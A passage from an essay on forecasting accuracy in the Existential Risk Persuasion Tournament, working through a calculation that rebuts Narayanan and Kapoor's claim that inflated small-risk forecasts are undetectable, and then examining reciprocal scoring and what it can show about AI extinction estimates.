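Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A score that combines both subjects can hide that someone is too doubtful about one kind of technology and too hopeful about another, so a good overall record doesn't rule out a consistent error about AI.

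Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. But an algorithm that assumes nothing will change would never predict an unprecedented disaster, so its success on these questions is no evidence that AI is safe. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they didn't beat the trend algorithm.

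Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions barely correlated with their estimates of any long-run risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Accuracy on so few questions is a noisy measure of skill, so a modest link could exist undetected. For now, neither side of the argument about AI extinction can claim that better forecasters agree with it.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

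Narayanan and Kapoor think scoring forecasts can't reveal that someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows and reports the true probability. G does too, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

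These figures assume that F and G forecast different sets of events. Most of the difference between their scores then comes from luck, since one may get easier questions. If they forecast the same events, that luck cancels out.

First, find G's average disadvantage. By the formula for the expected score, saying 1% when the true probability is p costs an extra (0.01 − p)². Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which F and G agree, this is

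∫₀^0.01 (0.01 − p)² dp = 0.01³/3 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷

Next, find how much the difference between their scores varies from one event to another. If they forecast different events, each score has a variance of about 0.039, so the difference has a variance of about 0.078. If they forecast the same events, the difference is zero except when p is below 1%, and it is large only when such an event happens. G then does better by about 2(0.01 − p). The variance is therefore about

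∫₀^0.01 p × 4(0.01 − p)² dp = 0.01⁴/3 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁹

Finally, find the number of events N at which F's average lead is 1.645 times its standard error, which corresponds to 95% on a bell curve:

N = 1.645² × variance / (average lead)²

| Events | Variance of the difference | N |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G | 0.078 | about 1.9 trillion |
| The same for both | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | about 80,000 |

Using the same events therefore reduces the number by a factor of more than 20 million. For the logarithmic score, it reduces the number from 100 million to about 110,000. These numbers are approximate, because in 80,000 events only about four with a probability below 1% would happen, and a bell curve describes such small counts badly.

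Real records are still far too short, with 380 questions in the Good Judgment data and 38 so far in the XPT. F would probably be slightly ahead of G after 380 events, because usually none of the events below 1% would have happened. But a third forecaster who said 0% for all of those events would probably be slightly ahead of F for the same reason, so a small lead on a short record isn't enough to tell an accurate forecaster from one who underestimates small risks.

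Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. In their example only 1 event in 100 has a probability below 1%, so only about 800 of the 80,000 events help to detect it. A tournament that asked only about such rare events could expose forecaster G with about 800 questions. Exposing someone who never goes below 0.1% would take about 8,000 questions about events with true probabilities under 0.1%. Organisers could conceivably collect that many, on events such as factory explosions and coups in stable countries. This would show who was good at estimating rare events with precedents, but the organisers would still have to decide whether that skill applies to AI.

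Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages inflated estimates. Because it punishes underestimates so severely, they think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report one near the top. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 1%. They maximize their expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher estimate but 5,000 times the lower one. But by de Finetti's theorem the average is also their credence, so the score isn't making them exaggerate.

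### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

For dates after 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why this might work. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two separate teams, and each person predicts the other team's median forecast, with a larger prize for a closer prediction. If everyone expects the other team to study the question carefully and answer honestly, each forecaster's best prediction of that median is their own best estimate of the truth.

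In an experiment with questions whose answers later became known, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to ordinary scoring. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group that had no reason to expect a score. The researchers then asked superforecasters to predict each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies the government didn't choose, but the researchers thought the resulting ranking of policies looked sensible in hindsight.

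The method depends on what forecasters expect one another to answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three agree. If all three give the same answer, whichever it is, none can gain by changing theirs alone. To rule out the lazy answers, the researchers assume that the others know at least one of the three always works hard, and that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer.

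The assumption that forecasters who work hard on a question will reach the same answer is doubtful for AI extinction, since experts and superforecasters worked on it for months and still disagreed widely. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, future forecasters could also agree simply by using the published XPT medians.

Private knowledge can cause trouble too. If a forecaster has read an important article in a language few people know, and the other team hasn't seen it, the forecaster should ignore it when predicting that team's median. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for facts that people accept once they see them, but it doesn't help a forecaster who finds an argument about AI convincing and knows that the other team has read and rejected it.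 To win, that forecaster has to predict the other team's answer, however mistaken it seems.

The XPT participants who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates for extinction caused by AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern for catastrophe and extinction from every source. Clancy reports that among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted others best put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this as a reason to prefer the lower estimates, since people who can predict their opponents' answers plausibly understand the opposing arguments best.

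But this pattern could appear even if nobody understood anything better than anyone else. People often assume that others think much as they do. Suppose the group's median is 1%, and everyone predicts it by going halfway from their own estimate to that figure. Someone who believes 0.1% predicts 0.55% and is off by less than half a percentage point. Someone who believes 30% predicts 15.5% and is off by 14.5 points. Because an estimate below the median can be at most one point away from it, a score based on distance in percentage points will make worried people look like poor judges of others. Comparing ratios would reduce this effect.

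The Olympiad question shows that a person can predict other people's forecasts accurately without predicting the event accurately. Someone who guessed in 2022 that superforecasters would put the chance of the gold-medal result at about 2% would have been almost exactly right about the superforecasters. If they had also made 2% their own forecast, they would have been badly wrong about AI.

Karger and Tetlock, who helped to organise the XPT, accept the distinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), they and Atanasov write that this kind of scoring has no objective truth to measure against, "only intersubjective truth". They recommend treating it as an imperfect substitute and trusting it only where it demonstrably helps, for example by predicting results that people can later check. They would also ask forecasters to predict others' answers to every long-range question,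 so that researchers can compare the two kinds of accuracy once the outcomes are known.

The XPT's next large group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and domain experts gave it 9%. Once the questions close, researchers will be able to see whether the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts in 2022 were also better at predicting events eight years ahead.
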